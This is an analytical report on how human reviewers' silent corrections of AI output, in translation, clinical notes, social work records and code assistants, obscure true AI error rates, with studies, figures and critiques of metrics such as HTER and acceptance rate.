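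The comparison has weaknesses. Four people are too few to represent a profession, and all the most serious errors in the finished texts came from a single abstract that one of them had edited. The researchers had also encouraged the experts to work on their own papers, where they would know exactly what each sentence should mean and probably have firm views on how to phrase it.

In this study, a developer could not have measured the value of the corrections with an automatic quality score. One widely used score, COMET, rose by less than one point after editing in both groups. On the researchers' own 100-point scale, based on the errors they found, the experts' editing raised quality by 26 points and the other group's by 16.

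Most of these experiments used dedicated translation systems, and current language models may make fewer errors or different ones. In *The impact of postediting on AI generative translation in Yemeni context* (2026), translators edited literary translations by ChatGPT. Some kept the output with minimal changes, which the paper interprets as a sign that they found it adequate. They may have, but professionals in *QE4PE* also left some serious planted errors uncorrected. The old error rates are out of date, but the ways people miss errors or rewrite good sentences may change more slowly.

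### What edit distance is good for

HTER is a form of edit distance, the smallest number of edits that turns one text into another. *Edit Distances and Their Applications to Downstream Tasks* (do Carmo and Kanojia, 2024) disputes a common assumption that such measures accurately capture both translators' work and the errors they correct. The software calculates a short series of edits between the two texts after the work is finished. A translator who deleted the sentence about the boiler and retyped it would get the same HTER as one who moved two words and removed a digit.

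The problem also affects translators' pay, because rates depend partly on how well people believe edit distance reflects effort. If an agency paid strictly by the number of edits, a translator could spend an hour checking a good translation and earn almost nothing.

Edit distance has a reasonable defence. In Scarton and colleagues' data, ranking segments by HTER matched ranking them by editing time fairly well, with a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation for crowd workers' quality ratings was only 0.52. Even do Carmo and Kanojia call edit distances a useful framework for evaluating machine translation, despite their limitations.

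Developers can also use HTER to compare systems if the editors and instructions stay the same. In Minder and colleagues' study, both groups edited DeepL's output least and eTranslation's most, and the researchers' own error count put the three systems in the same order. But DeepL had an HTER of 13.8 when the experts edited it, while eTranslation had 10.6 when the linguists and translators did. A developer who compared those two figures would choose eTranslation, the worst of the three systems.

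### Who keeps the corrections

In commercial work, the corrected text often stays in a translation management system, the software an agency or company uses to organise and store its translations. According to *Post-editing*, a guide from Across, which sells such software, the customer connects an engine such as DeepL or Google Translate through an API. The engine supplies a first translation and the post-editor corrects it inside the system, so the engine's developer doesn't see the corrected text unless the customer or the software vendor sends it back.

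The customer may not have a record of the error either. Management systems usually include a translation memory, which stores original sentences with their approved translations so that translators can reuse them. If it keeps only those two texts, the agency has the right date on file but no record of the machine's error. A freelancer who works in the agency's online system may not have a copy of anything.

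The maker of the editing tool may hold a more detailed record. Zouhar and colleagues' experiment used a tool from the company Memsource that logged thinking and editing time for every segment. Memsource helped run the study, and a Czech translation agency supplied the translations. Google and Microsoft had built two of the systems tested, but neither company had an author on the study.

A developer is better placed to learn about errors when it builds an engine for one customer. Fischer and Läubli worked for TextShuttle, a machine translation company, and trained the system in their experiment on between 0.5 and 1.2 million segments per language from the insurer's field. A customer with its own engine has a reason to share corrected translations, because they could improve the next version. But the corrections would have no effect until somebody retrained the system, and the developer could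 identify the old errors only if the customer had also kept the raw output.

Developers have more open access to research data, because the *DivEMT* and *QE4PE* researchers and Zouhar and colleagues all published their translators' corrections for anyone to download. Publication takes time, however. The *DivEMT* researchers collected Google's translations in October 2021 and released the corrections the following year. Commercial systems change without notice, as *DivEMT* warns, so the version that made the errors may no longer have been in use by the time Google's engineers could read the corrections.

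## Errors caught and missed in medical and office drafts

A translator can check a machine's sentence against the original text, but a doctor or social worker who signs a machine-drafted record often has only her memory of a conversation to rely on. People who read the record later see only the signed version. Researchers have studied these corrections by comparing versions of a document before and after each person worked on it, and by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the professionals fixed.

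### Three versions of 217 dictated notes

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 physicians at two American hospital groups dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcript of each recording, replaying the audio at different speeds, and counted the differences between that transcript and each version of the note.

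| | Software's text | After the transcriptionist | After the physician signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Notes with at least one error | 209 | 129 | 92 |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 138 | 32 | 17 |

The signed notes contained one error in about 340 words, but the software had made one in every 13 or 14. Anyone who judged the software by the signed notes would underestimate its error rate by a factor of about 25.

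The detection rate depends on whether the researcher counts errors or notes. The transcriptionists and physicians together removed 96% of the errors, but only about 56% of the notes that started with errors ended up with none. Both are net figures, because people also add errors, as when one transcriptionist typed "hom" for "him".

Transcriptionists corrected most of the errors before the physicians saw the text. The physicians then removed 29% of the remaining errors, and about half of the clinically significant ones, which could change how someone interprets the note. These figures probably understate what a physician would catch in raw output, because the transcriptionists had presumably already fixed glaring errors such as "neck veins are evaluated" where the physician had said to follow up in three to five days. Half of the notes also waited more than 23 hours for a signature, and by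 then the physician may have forgotten the exact words.

Some physicians seem to have barely read the notes they signed. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a blank with question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained such marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Other errors were much harder to see. One physician prescribed oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back.

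An audit like this measures what people did in their ordinary work, without telling them to look for errors. But it requires the audio and many hours of labour, and it still misses some errors. In a sample of 33 notes, each of the two annotators missed about 22% of the errors the other had found.

A simple count of edits would not have measured the software's errors. Transcriptionists made stylistic changes to 180 of the 217 notes, and physicians made them to 71. Physicians also added information to 59 notes, but they may have forgotten to dictate it, which would not be the software's error.

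Speech recognition has improved a lot since 2016, so the 7.4% figure is out of date. Many hospitals also no longer use transcriptionists, and physicians there correct the software's text themselves. Zhou and colleagues warned that this could leave more errors in the record if clinicians lacked the time to review their notes properly.

### AI scribes and signed notes

Errors are harder to count in an AI scribe's notes than in dictated ones. A physician who dictates speaks every word the note should contain, so a researcher can mark each word right or wrong. An AI scribe drafts a summary from the audio of a consultation, and two good doctors might want different summaries.

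*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares drafts from two commercial AI scribes with the signed versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. It groups the changes into 713 edits and labels each by content, some with more than one label. Tests, procedures and orders featured in 40% of the edits, symptoms in 30%, medications in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. Only 7% were swaps between medical and everyday terms, and 3% were changes to tone.

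This is weak evidence that scribes get many clinical facts wrong, although some of the edits clearly were repairs. One clinician replaced "Keppra one pump BID" with "Keppra 500 mg BID", since Keppra is an epilepsy drug that people usually take as tablets. But the researchers also counted changing "cramping" to "cramping at night" as a clinical edit, and the draft may have been accurate if the patient never mentioned the night. They had no audio and did not check whether either version was correct. They also sampled only notes that somebody had edited, so their figures can't yield p, d or even the edit rate.

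For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), the same team asked 30 clinicians why they edit. Seventeen mentioned correcting inaccuracies, 26 making notes more professional or quicker to read, 25 adding detail for their specialty, and 25 meeting billing or legal requirements. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", in case the diagnosis turned out differently. These figures count people rather than edits, and most of the interviewees were heavy users of the scribe, but the figures suggest that preference edits and additions are common in these notes.

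Some of the inaccuracies were serious. Clinicians described one scribe draft that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient, and another that included a different patient's chemotherapy orders because a nurse had come into the room to discuss them. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a 2026 account of one clinic's experience, gives Dutch examples. The clinic's scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* (plant care) and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun.

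A cardiologist is unlikely to sign a note about plant care. Omissions are more dangerous because a draft can read well without the missing fact. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that people find omissions particularly hard to spot and that researchers seldom measure how much editing the drafts need. In one simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (2025), some clinicians reported that editing and proofreading cancelled out the time the scribe had saved.

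A hospital can ask its doctors to write down the errors they find. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in July and August 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and completed a survey on 356 of them. The survey covered accidental inclusions, omissions, hallucinations and bias, and how much harm each error could do if uncorrected. Such a survey raises the report rate by recording corrections that would otherwise have been silent, but it can't raise the detection rate in the same way, because physicians can report only errors they have noticed. The share of drafts they mark as faulty therefore estimates the error rate multiplied by the detection rate (p × d), not the error rate itself (p).

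The vendor in that pilot also reported the percentage of text that physicians had edited, so at least one vendor could measure how much they changed, even if it couldn't tell why.

In England, some errors were found only after the clinician had approved the note. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported a warning from Healthwatch England, the patients' watchdog for the National Health Service (NHS). The NHS uses 27 different scribes. Guillaud (2026) writes in *La transcription automatique en ses limites* that patients often spotted the mistakes and that a system is needed to report and correct them. The medicines regulator has decided not to classify scribes as medical devices, and Guillaud writes that this leaves no England-wide oversight of their safety.

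### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Stage audits and surveys both depend on someone finding the errors, a problem researchers can avoid by planting them. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained a serious error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination, one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

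The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the 20 physicians missed, on average, about two thirds of the faulty drafts. That puts d, the share of faulty drafts caught, at about 0.33, less than half the 70% assumed for the housing office. At least 13 physicians missed each error. Only one fixed all four drafts, and only five noticed the problem with the child's draft.

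Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without edits, but at least 13 missed the error in it. So at least four physicians edited each draft and still left the error in. A vendor that assumed every edited draft had been corrected would count those physicians as having caught the error.

Nineteen of the physicians found the drafts helpful, 18 said they trusted them, and 15 thought they were safe to use, although all but one had just sent at least one reply with a planted error.

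The detection rate here is low, but the translators in *QE4PE* and the reviewers in *EduPanel* also missed many of the planted errors.

With only four errors, the average depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. More obvious errors would probably have raised it. The experiment also can't show how often real drafts are wrong, because the researchers chose to make four of the 18 drafts wrong.

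It's hard to say whether the physicians checked more or less carefully than they would at work. They may have been less careful because no real patient could come to harm. But the researchers had asked them to review the drafts, and a doctor answering messages between appointments might be more rushed. Biro and colleagues suggest that mostly correct drafts made the physicians less vigilant. If so, physicians might catch an even smaller share of errors in practice when fewer than four in 18 drafts are wrong.

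### Drafted replies in real inboxes

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians answer messages, according to Medical Economics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. Most of the studies tested models on simulated messages or on real ones without the patients' names. In the live pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of them before sending. The drafts were generally longer than the replies clinicians wrote themselves. Results were mixed on whether the drafts saved time, although many clinicians felt their workload had fallen.

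Low use doesn't mean most of the drafts were wrong. A doctor may skip an accurate draft because it is four paragraphs long and the patient asked a yes-or-no question. She may also prefer to phone the patient, or may not have opened the draft.

The editing figures have a similar problem. Suppose doctors use 20 of 100 drafts and edit 19 of them. The edit rate among used drafts is 95%, but those edits could all be to greetings and sign-offs, and the rate leaves out the other 80 drafts. When people edit nearly everything, d and q are both close to one, so the Rogan–Gladen correction is little help.

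Comparing drafts with doctors' own replies avoids some of these problems. Researchers at Dartmouth College studied 146,000 messages between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, according to C4TBH's *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*. They compared replies from six models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, with the replies clinicians had written. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and extra details in the drafts can leave physicians with more editing, and C4TBH's summary adds that this can take longer than writing a reply from scratch. Physicians would therefore have good reason to ignore even a draft whose only fault was too much detail.

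The clinician's reply is an imperfect standard. A draft can differ from it and still be right, and if the clinician left out something important, a better draft would count against the model. The comparison also can't measure d, because the clinicians wrote their replies without seeing the drafts.

Experts can instead judge the drafts directly. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (2025) describes a study in which two paediatricians reviewed GPT-4's replies to messages from teenagers' accounts, with a third to settle disagreements. Parents had written some of these messages, and the model failed to recognise this 24% of the time. This kind of review gives developers an error rate for one fault without relying on a busy doctor to notice it.

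Physicians in the live pilots seem to have edited more than those in Biro and colleagues' experiment, where, for each faulty draft, at least a third sent it unedited. Physicians may take more care when the patient is real. But those in the pilots could also choose which drafts to use, and many of their edits may have been unrelated to errors, so the pilots don't show how many errors a working physician catches.

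### Social workers and the records they sign

British councils have quickly adopted AI transcription. Social workers record a visit or meeting, and the tool produces a transcript, a summary or a full case note. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Imogen Parker (2026) reports that one such tool was in use in 85 local authorities in 2025. Parker is an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studied these tools across 17 local authorities.

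The institute's researchers conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers in England and Scotland. One of the researchers, Oliver Bruff, described the results at a February 2026 webinar, whose transcript appears in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*. One social worker's draft contained a claim that a person had symptoms of suicidal ideation, which nobody had discussed in the conversation. The social worker noticed the claim and removed it before the note went into the council's records. Others found the wrong people's names, or a paragraph about the weather where the note should have covered a child's distress at their parents' arguments.

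The social workers made these corrections themselves, and the councils held them responsible for doing so. Some skimmed the draft for two minutes and pasted it into the council's system, while others checked it line by line and saved no time. The share of errors they caught probably varied just as much, but nobody has measured it.

Interviews are a poor way to find out how many AI errors remain in finished records. None of the social workers believed that any remained in their own records, but several had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' work. Both reports could be honest, because people don't know about the errors they missed. The reports about colleagues are better evidence that errors get through, but they don't show how often.

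In Dumfries and Galloway, a council area in southern Scotland, social workers must edit every note their tool, Magic Notes, produces. Stephen Morgan, who runs the service, told a webinar that about 300 staff use it regularly. The rule may encourage staff to read the drafts, but if everyone follows it, the edit rate will be 100% whatever the tool's error rate. The council has also asked managers to check that records are personal to the family and don't read as if AI had written them. A manager who wasn't at the visit can spot a generic phrase more easily than a false statement about what a child said.

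An accuracy figure can leave out the errors that matter most. In a pilot of Magic Notes, the children's charity Coram (2025) reported that transcripts were over 96% accurate, against a target of 85%, and that staff completed case notes and assessments 50% to 60% faster. If the accuracy figure refers to words, up to 200 words in a 5,000-word conversation could be wrong. A summary can also be wrong even when the transcript is perfect. The report of suicidal ideation described something nobody had said, so the error could have arisen when the tool wrote the note. Social workers in the pilot also often changed the text to suit their own writing style, which would make corrections of errors harder to identify in an edit log.

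According to Bruff, councils' evaluations tend to measure efficiency rather than the quality of records, which is one reason nobody can say how often errors occur across the care system. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* says the institute's report called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch". Measuring only time saved can even reward missed errors, because a social worker who stops checking drafts saves more time.

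The public may assume that human checking is more dependable than anyone has shown. Jed Meers of the University of York described to the same webinar a survey experiment in which English carers read about a social care assessment. Their opinion of the process fell sharply when the description didn't mention a social worker checking the AI's summary, though they had no way of knowing how many errors the check would catch.

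Bruff did not mention anyone telling the supplier about the false report of suicidal ideation. Suppliers have some chance to learn of such errors. Parker writes that some specialist companies commit to running a pilot and evaluation with every council that buys their tool. The maker of a general-purpose assistant is less likely to learn of errors when staff use it without official approval, because the council may not know they are using it, let alone pass on corrections.

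An error that a social worker misses may reach the court. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reported a warning that the tools were affecting the integrity of social workers' documents and posed significant risks to family justice. A judge who reads the final record can't see which parts a machine drafted or how carefully the social worker checked them. Some police forces have banned the tools from their meetings with social workers and children because of concerns about accuracy.

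The Ministry of Justice and HM Prison & Probation Service developed Justice Transcribe, which probation officers in England and Wales use to record notes of their meetings. The people who correct the drafts and the people who maintain the tool therefore work for the same government department, and they could share corrections without sending case notes to an outside supplier. But the main benefit that Scottish Legal News reported in *England: AI transcription tool saves probation officers time* was again saved time. A National Audit Office case study estimated that the tool could save 450,000 staff hours a year.

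## Acceptance rates and edits in code editors

A code editor can record every change a programmer makes to an AI suggestion, and companies have collected such records from thousands of programmers. But the figures they give customers usually don't cover corrections made after the programmer accepts the suggestion.

### From suggestion to commit

Suppose a programmer is writing software that lists a housing office's upcoming inspections. Her AI assistant suggests the line `if visit.date > today:` in grey text, and she presses Tab to accept it. A minute later she notices that the list leaves out today's inspections, so she changes `>` to `>=`. That evening she commits the file to the project's repository.

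The editor can log each step. It first registers an opportunity, a point where a suggestion might be useful, and the assistant may then show one. The programmer accepts it, dismisses it or keeps typing. If she accepts it, she may later edit or delete it, and whatever remains goes into the commit. Here the assistant made an error and the programmer fixed it, so the repository contains only the correct line. A log that ended at acceptance would show a 100% acceptance rate, with one suggestion and one acceptance.

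GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics* groups the figures customers receive into adoption, engagement, acceptance rate, lines of code and pull requests. The lines-of-code figures cover how much code Copilot suggested and how much it added to or deleted from the editor. The pull-request figures include how many proposed changes a team merged and how long that took. None of these categories covers whether programmers corrected the suggestions they had accepted.

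In July 2026, GitHub announced in *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* that the command-line version of Copilot now reports how many lines it suggests, a figure that had always been zero. Newer versions also avoid counting the same edit twice. These changes make the counts of suggestions and acceptances more accurate, but they don't add data on later corrections.

GitHub presents acceptance as a sign of trust as well as usefulness. It recommends that managers track the trend in acceptance to see whether developers trust Copilot's output, although it also advises them to look at several figures together. Acceptance may well be a good measure of trust, but people who trust a tool more may also check it less, so the acceptance rate could rise while developers catch a smaller share of its errors.

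The count also misses some suggestions that people use. GitHub doesn't count text that someone copies with Ctrl+C instead of the Copy button. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), a study of students, recorded 71 slow acceptances, in which a student typed out a suggestion by hand instead of pressing Tab. In 53 of them, the student modified the code immediately afterwards. A log of Tab presses would miss most of these cases, including the corrections.

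### What acceptance predicts

The best evidence for acceptance rate comes from GitHub's own researchers. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) emailed a survey to 17,420 users of a free preview of Copilot and matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of telemetry. Respondents rated twelve statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", on a five-point scale, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score for perceived productivity.

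Over the four weeks, the average respondent's editor registered 13,085 opportunities. Copilot showed 1,872 suggestions, and the respondent accepted 504 of them, or 27%. The software then checked each accepted suggestion after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds to see whether it was unchanged or "mostly unchanged". A suggestion was mostly unchanged if the Levenshtein distance, a character-level edit distance, between the accepted and current versions was under 33%.

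The study's appendix gives two average retention rates, and the difference between them is the share of accepted suggestions that had received only small edits.

| Time since acceptance | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Small edits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% | 22% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% | 24% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% | 26% |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% | 30% |

After ten minutes, programmers had changed more than half of the suggestions they had accepted. They had deleted or heavily rewritten about a quarter. But many errors in code are small. The programmer who changed `>` to `>=` added one character to a line of 22, so her suggestion would count as mostly unchanged even though the original gave the wrong result. The average accepted suggestion was 53 characters long, and a programmer could change 17 of them with the suggestion still counting as mostly unchanged.

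The stricter measure would count her repair, but it would also count a renamed variable. Neither measure can distinguish a correct suggestion from a wrong one that nobody has noticed, because the code stays unchanged in both cases. Ten minutes is also a short time to find a bug, especially one that appears only when the program runs on real data.

Ziegler and colleagues found that acceptance rate had a correlation of 0.24 with perceived productivity, the highest of any measure they tested. The share of accepted suggestions that remained unchanged after 30 seconds had a correlation of 0.06, and the share unchanged after ten minutes had a correlation of zero. People who had to change more of what they accepted therefore felt about as productive as everyone else. The researchers had expected retention to predict productivity better than acceptance did, because a suggestion that someone has to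 delete wastes time.

The researchers' explanation is that a rough suggestion can still be a useful template. A programmer may save more time by repairing ten difficult lines than by accepting one obvious line she could have typed herself. A company that wants to know whether people like its product therefore has good reason to measure acceptance. But acceptance can't measure correctness, because the rough template and the perfect line each count as one acceptance.

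The correlation of 0.24 is also weak, because it means acceptance rate accounts for only about 6% of the variation in people's scores. The survey measured opinions about productivity and did not cover how often the suggestions were wrong.

### How the rate can change when the model doesn't

Acceptance depends partly on who is using the tool. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to come from developers who had accepted a larger share of suggestions in the past. In Ziegler and colleagues' data, users in the United States accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends and 21.2% during typical working hours. The time itself mattered little compared with who was working then and whether those were their usual hours. A developer who compared weekday and weekend acceptance rates might therefore think that an unchanged model had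 improved.

Vendors can also raise the acceptance rate by changing which suggestions they show. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that JetBrains, which makes code editors, added to hide suggestions that users would probably reject. Its cloud-based assistant had an acceptance rate of about 30%. In tests, the rate for users with the filter was 33% higher for Python, 47% higher for Java and 48% higher for Kotlin than for users without it. From 30%, increases of that size would bring the rate to between 40% and 44%.

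The filter also hid code that wouldn't compile, so it may have reduced the error rate among the suggestions people saw, but the language model was no better at writing code. The share of code that users wrote with the assistant's help appeared to fall by 10% to 14%, although these drops were not statistically significant.

Ziegler and colleagues warned that splitting each Copilot suggestion in half and offering the two parts in turn would probably turn one acceptance into two without any benefit to the user. They considered acceptance rate useful for comparing small changes to a model but did not recommend it as the only measure of quality.

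GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. A closing bracket, for example, is easy to accept but saves hardly any work. GitHub therefore began to optimise for other measures as well, including the number of characters that programmers accept and keep. It reported that a new model increased this number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

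Counting retained characters is an improvement because it gives no credit for code that people accept and soon delete, but it is still a poor measure of errors. The programmer in the example keeps all 22 of the original characters whether she fixes the error by adding an equals sign or misses it.

A measure that counts retained characters might also reward unnecessary text, because a programmer in a hurry may leave a pointless comment in place. During training, an early version of GitHub's new model learned to write overly long completions with too many comments, and the company had to add limits. GitHub does not attribute this to the retention measure.

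GitHub did more than any other company to establish acceptance rate as a measure, but doesn't rely on it to find out whether the code works. Before releasing a model, GitHub has it complete code in existing projects, then builds the projects and runs their tests. Another language model also scores the completions for quality, relevance and helpfulness. GitHub uses acceptance and retention later, to compare versions among real users.

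Retention can also rise for reasons unrelated to quality. In *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), a laboratory study of Amazon's coding assistant, participants kept 39% of its lines of code unedited in the first task, 58% in the second and 66% in the third, even though the tasks became harder. The researchers suggest that participants had become more confident in the assistant. The later tasks may instead have suited it better, and a developer who saw only the three percentages could not tell which explanation was right.

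### What Google's programmers did next

Google has fuller records than most vendors because it makes both the editor and the AI tool that its programmers use. *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) studies logs from Google's Transform Code tool. A programmer selects some code and types a short request, such as "simplify this". The tool proposes an edit, which the programmer can accept or discard.

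The logs covered 27 January to 23 February 2025 and included actions as small as pressing Enter. The researchers looked at what programmers did next in the same part of the code, up to ten minutes later. They included only people who had used the tool at least 24 times that month, to leave out those just trying it.

| Next recorded action | After accepting | After rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting | 32.9% | 20.1% |
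| Typing | 28.7% | 33.5% |
| Making a new request | 11.9% | 24.3% |
| Pasting | 5.8% | 9.2% |
| Cutting | 5.1% | 3.1% |

These figures are shares of the accepted edits that someone touched again within ten minutes, not of all accepted edits. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) treats them as shares of all accepted edits when it says that Google's developers directly edited the code 62% of the time after accepting a suggestion. The 62% is the sum of the figures for deleting and typing.

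The difference could be large. Suppose programmers accept 1,000 edits and return to the same code within ten minutes in 300 cases. If they start by deleting or typing in 62% of those cases, that is 186 cases, or 18.6% of the accepted edits. Nam and colleagues did not report how many accepted edits had no follow-up, so the true share could be much higher or lower than in this example.

Some of the deleting and typing was probably ordinary work. The tool discards an edit when a programmer rejects it, so anything she deletes next must be other code, yet deleting still made up a fifth of the recorded actions after a rejection. Deleting was more common after an acceptance, which fits the researchers' view that people often refine the edits they accept. But people may accept and reject edits in different kinds of code, so the difference between the two rates can't be used to calculate what share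 of deletions were repairs.

One clearer sign of trouble in the logs is a repeated request, since someone who has just received the right edit has little reason to ask for it again. In a set of about 100,000 requests, roughly 7% repeated the previous request word for word, within ten minutes and within three lines of the same place. These repeats can help Google find failures, but they don't capture the errors that programmers quietly fix by hand.

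Even a clear failure may not be entirely the model's fault. In one example, a programmer asked the tool to simplify some code, and it returned a shorter version that behaved differently. She had probably wanted the behaviour to stay the same but hadn't said so. The researchers took a set of unsatisfactory edits and inferred what the programmers had wanted from their later code. With a better-worded request, the tool could produce an equivalent result in about 60% of cases. Those programmers would still have had to correct the code, but a developer might reasonably treat a vague request differently from a bug.

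### Changed functionality

Liang and colleagues followed accepted suggestions for longer than ten minutes. Their dataset, DECODE, comes from a VS Code extension that offers suggestions from many different models. If users gave permission, the extension saved the file whenever they paused for a second. The dataset contains 53,614 pairs of code before and after an edit, from 1,141 developers. Liang and colleagues also used it to test whether models could predict the edits.

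Developers abandoned 31% of the suggestions within 15 minutes of accepting them. More than a fifth of first edits removed the suggestion. Many other suggestions remained almost unchanged, and in 36% of cases the developer had written less than 5% of the final code. A dashboard that recorded only acceptance would count all of these suggestions as equally successful.

The researchers used a language model to sort the edits by type. Its labels matched human raters' labels in 94% of 120 sampled pairs.

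| Type of edit | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Changing functionality | 56% | Adding a method, changing the logic |
| Improving quality | 14% | Fixing syntax, adding comments |
| Customising | 10% | Renaming a variable, changing a value |
| Removing | 9% | Deleting the suggestion or commenting it out |

The shares add up to 89%. The scheme also had a label for unchanged lines, which may account for the rest.

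Each type of edit can include both corrections of errors and changes of preference, so the 56% can't be treated as errors and the other edits as preferences. Changing `>` to `>=` would count as a change of functionality because it alters the program's logic, but so would adding a feature that the programmer had only just thought of. The dataset's examples of improving quality include adding a missing bracket, which fixes an error that would stop the program from running, but the same category includes adding a comment. Changing a value could also be either a repair or a matter of taste.

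The timing suggests that many of the functional changes were new work. On average, developers removed suggestions after 24 minutes, made quality edits after 28 minutes, and made functional changes after 59 minutes. A developer who returns to a line an hour later may be building on it, but she may also have just run the program and found that today's inspections were missing.

The type of edit also barely depended on which of the 20 models had written the code. These ranged from small models to the best available in early 2025, and some presumably made more mistakes than others. If so, the mix of edits is a poor indicator of a model's error rate. But DECODE includes only accepted suggestions, and developers may have rejected more of the weaker models' suggestions.

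How the researchers built the dataset also affects these figures. They began with 4,110 developers who had accepted suggestions and ended up with just over a quarter of them. To make sure they were still following the same code, they discarded later versions that no longer resembled the original, but kept complete deletions. In preliminary tests, about a third of the extracted snippets fell below the similarity threshold. The dataset could therefore exclude thoroughly rewritten suggestions while keeping deleted ones.

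The researchers also searched for files that were likely to contain edits, so they may have missed suggestions that developers accepted and never edited. The 31% therefore applies to the suggestions in DECODE, and the share for all accepted suggestions could be quite different. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers may abandon less of what current models write.

### Time spent cleaning up

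Edit logs can show how much code people change, but not how long they spend reading it before deciding to change it. Screen recordings can show this reading time, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, collected them during a randomised trial of the AI coding tools available between February and June 2025.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers to work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

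The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the code generations they received in Cursor, and the code they accepted could still need work. All of them reported having to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to clean it up. One described accepting code and then doing a lot of work to simplify it. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code.

The researchers labelled recordings of 44 tasks in which programmers could use AI, and found that the programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour task, which was roughly the average length. The figure includes reading as well as fixing, and time spent on code that the programmer then rejected, so it doesn't measure silent correction alone. Some of the cleanup was also to meet the projects' style rules. But someone who looked only at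 the finished code would see almost none of this work, because the projects had strict standards and approved code rarely contained mistakes.

The trial became well known for finding that tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI, although the programmers estimated afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster. That misjudgment weakens the case for acceptance rate, since Ziegler and colleagues had tested it against people's own sense of their productivity. If programmers can misjudge whether a tool saves time, they may also fail to notice how much time they spend correcting its output.

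The size of the slowdown is uncertain. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reanalysed METR's public data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how the average is defined. The same data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks, because nobody did the same task both with and without AI.

Lijo also argues for counting the errors that remain, because people can improve their time figures by not checking, as can happen with social workers' notes. A programmer who never checked AI code would spend no time cleaning it up.

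Clean-up time doesn't fall in proportion to the error rate either. In Lijo's mathematical model, a worker who knows the error rate p and weighs the costs correctly will check for κ × ln(p/p₀) minutes, where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is present and p₀ is the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile. If κ is five minutes, reducing the error rate from 20% to 2% cuts checking by about 11.5 minutes per task. If p₀ is 0.85%, as in Lijo's example, the worker delivers errors in 0.85% of tasks both before and after the improvement. The AI model would make a tenth as many errors, but neither a count of later defects nor the time saved would show how much it had improved. Real users seldom know the error rate, so this is a prediction about ideal behaviour.

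METR's clean-up figures are already old. It began a second experiment in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the results were unreliable because too many programmers were unwilling to work without AI. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the time tasks took by 18% for ten programmers from the original trial and by 4% for 47 new recruits, but both confidence intervals included no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up such programmers by early 2026, but that its data were only weak evidence of how much.

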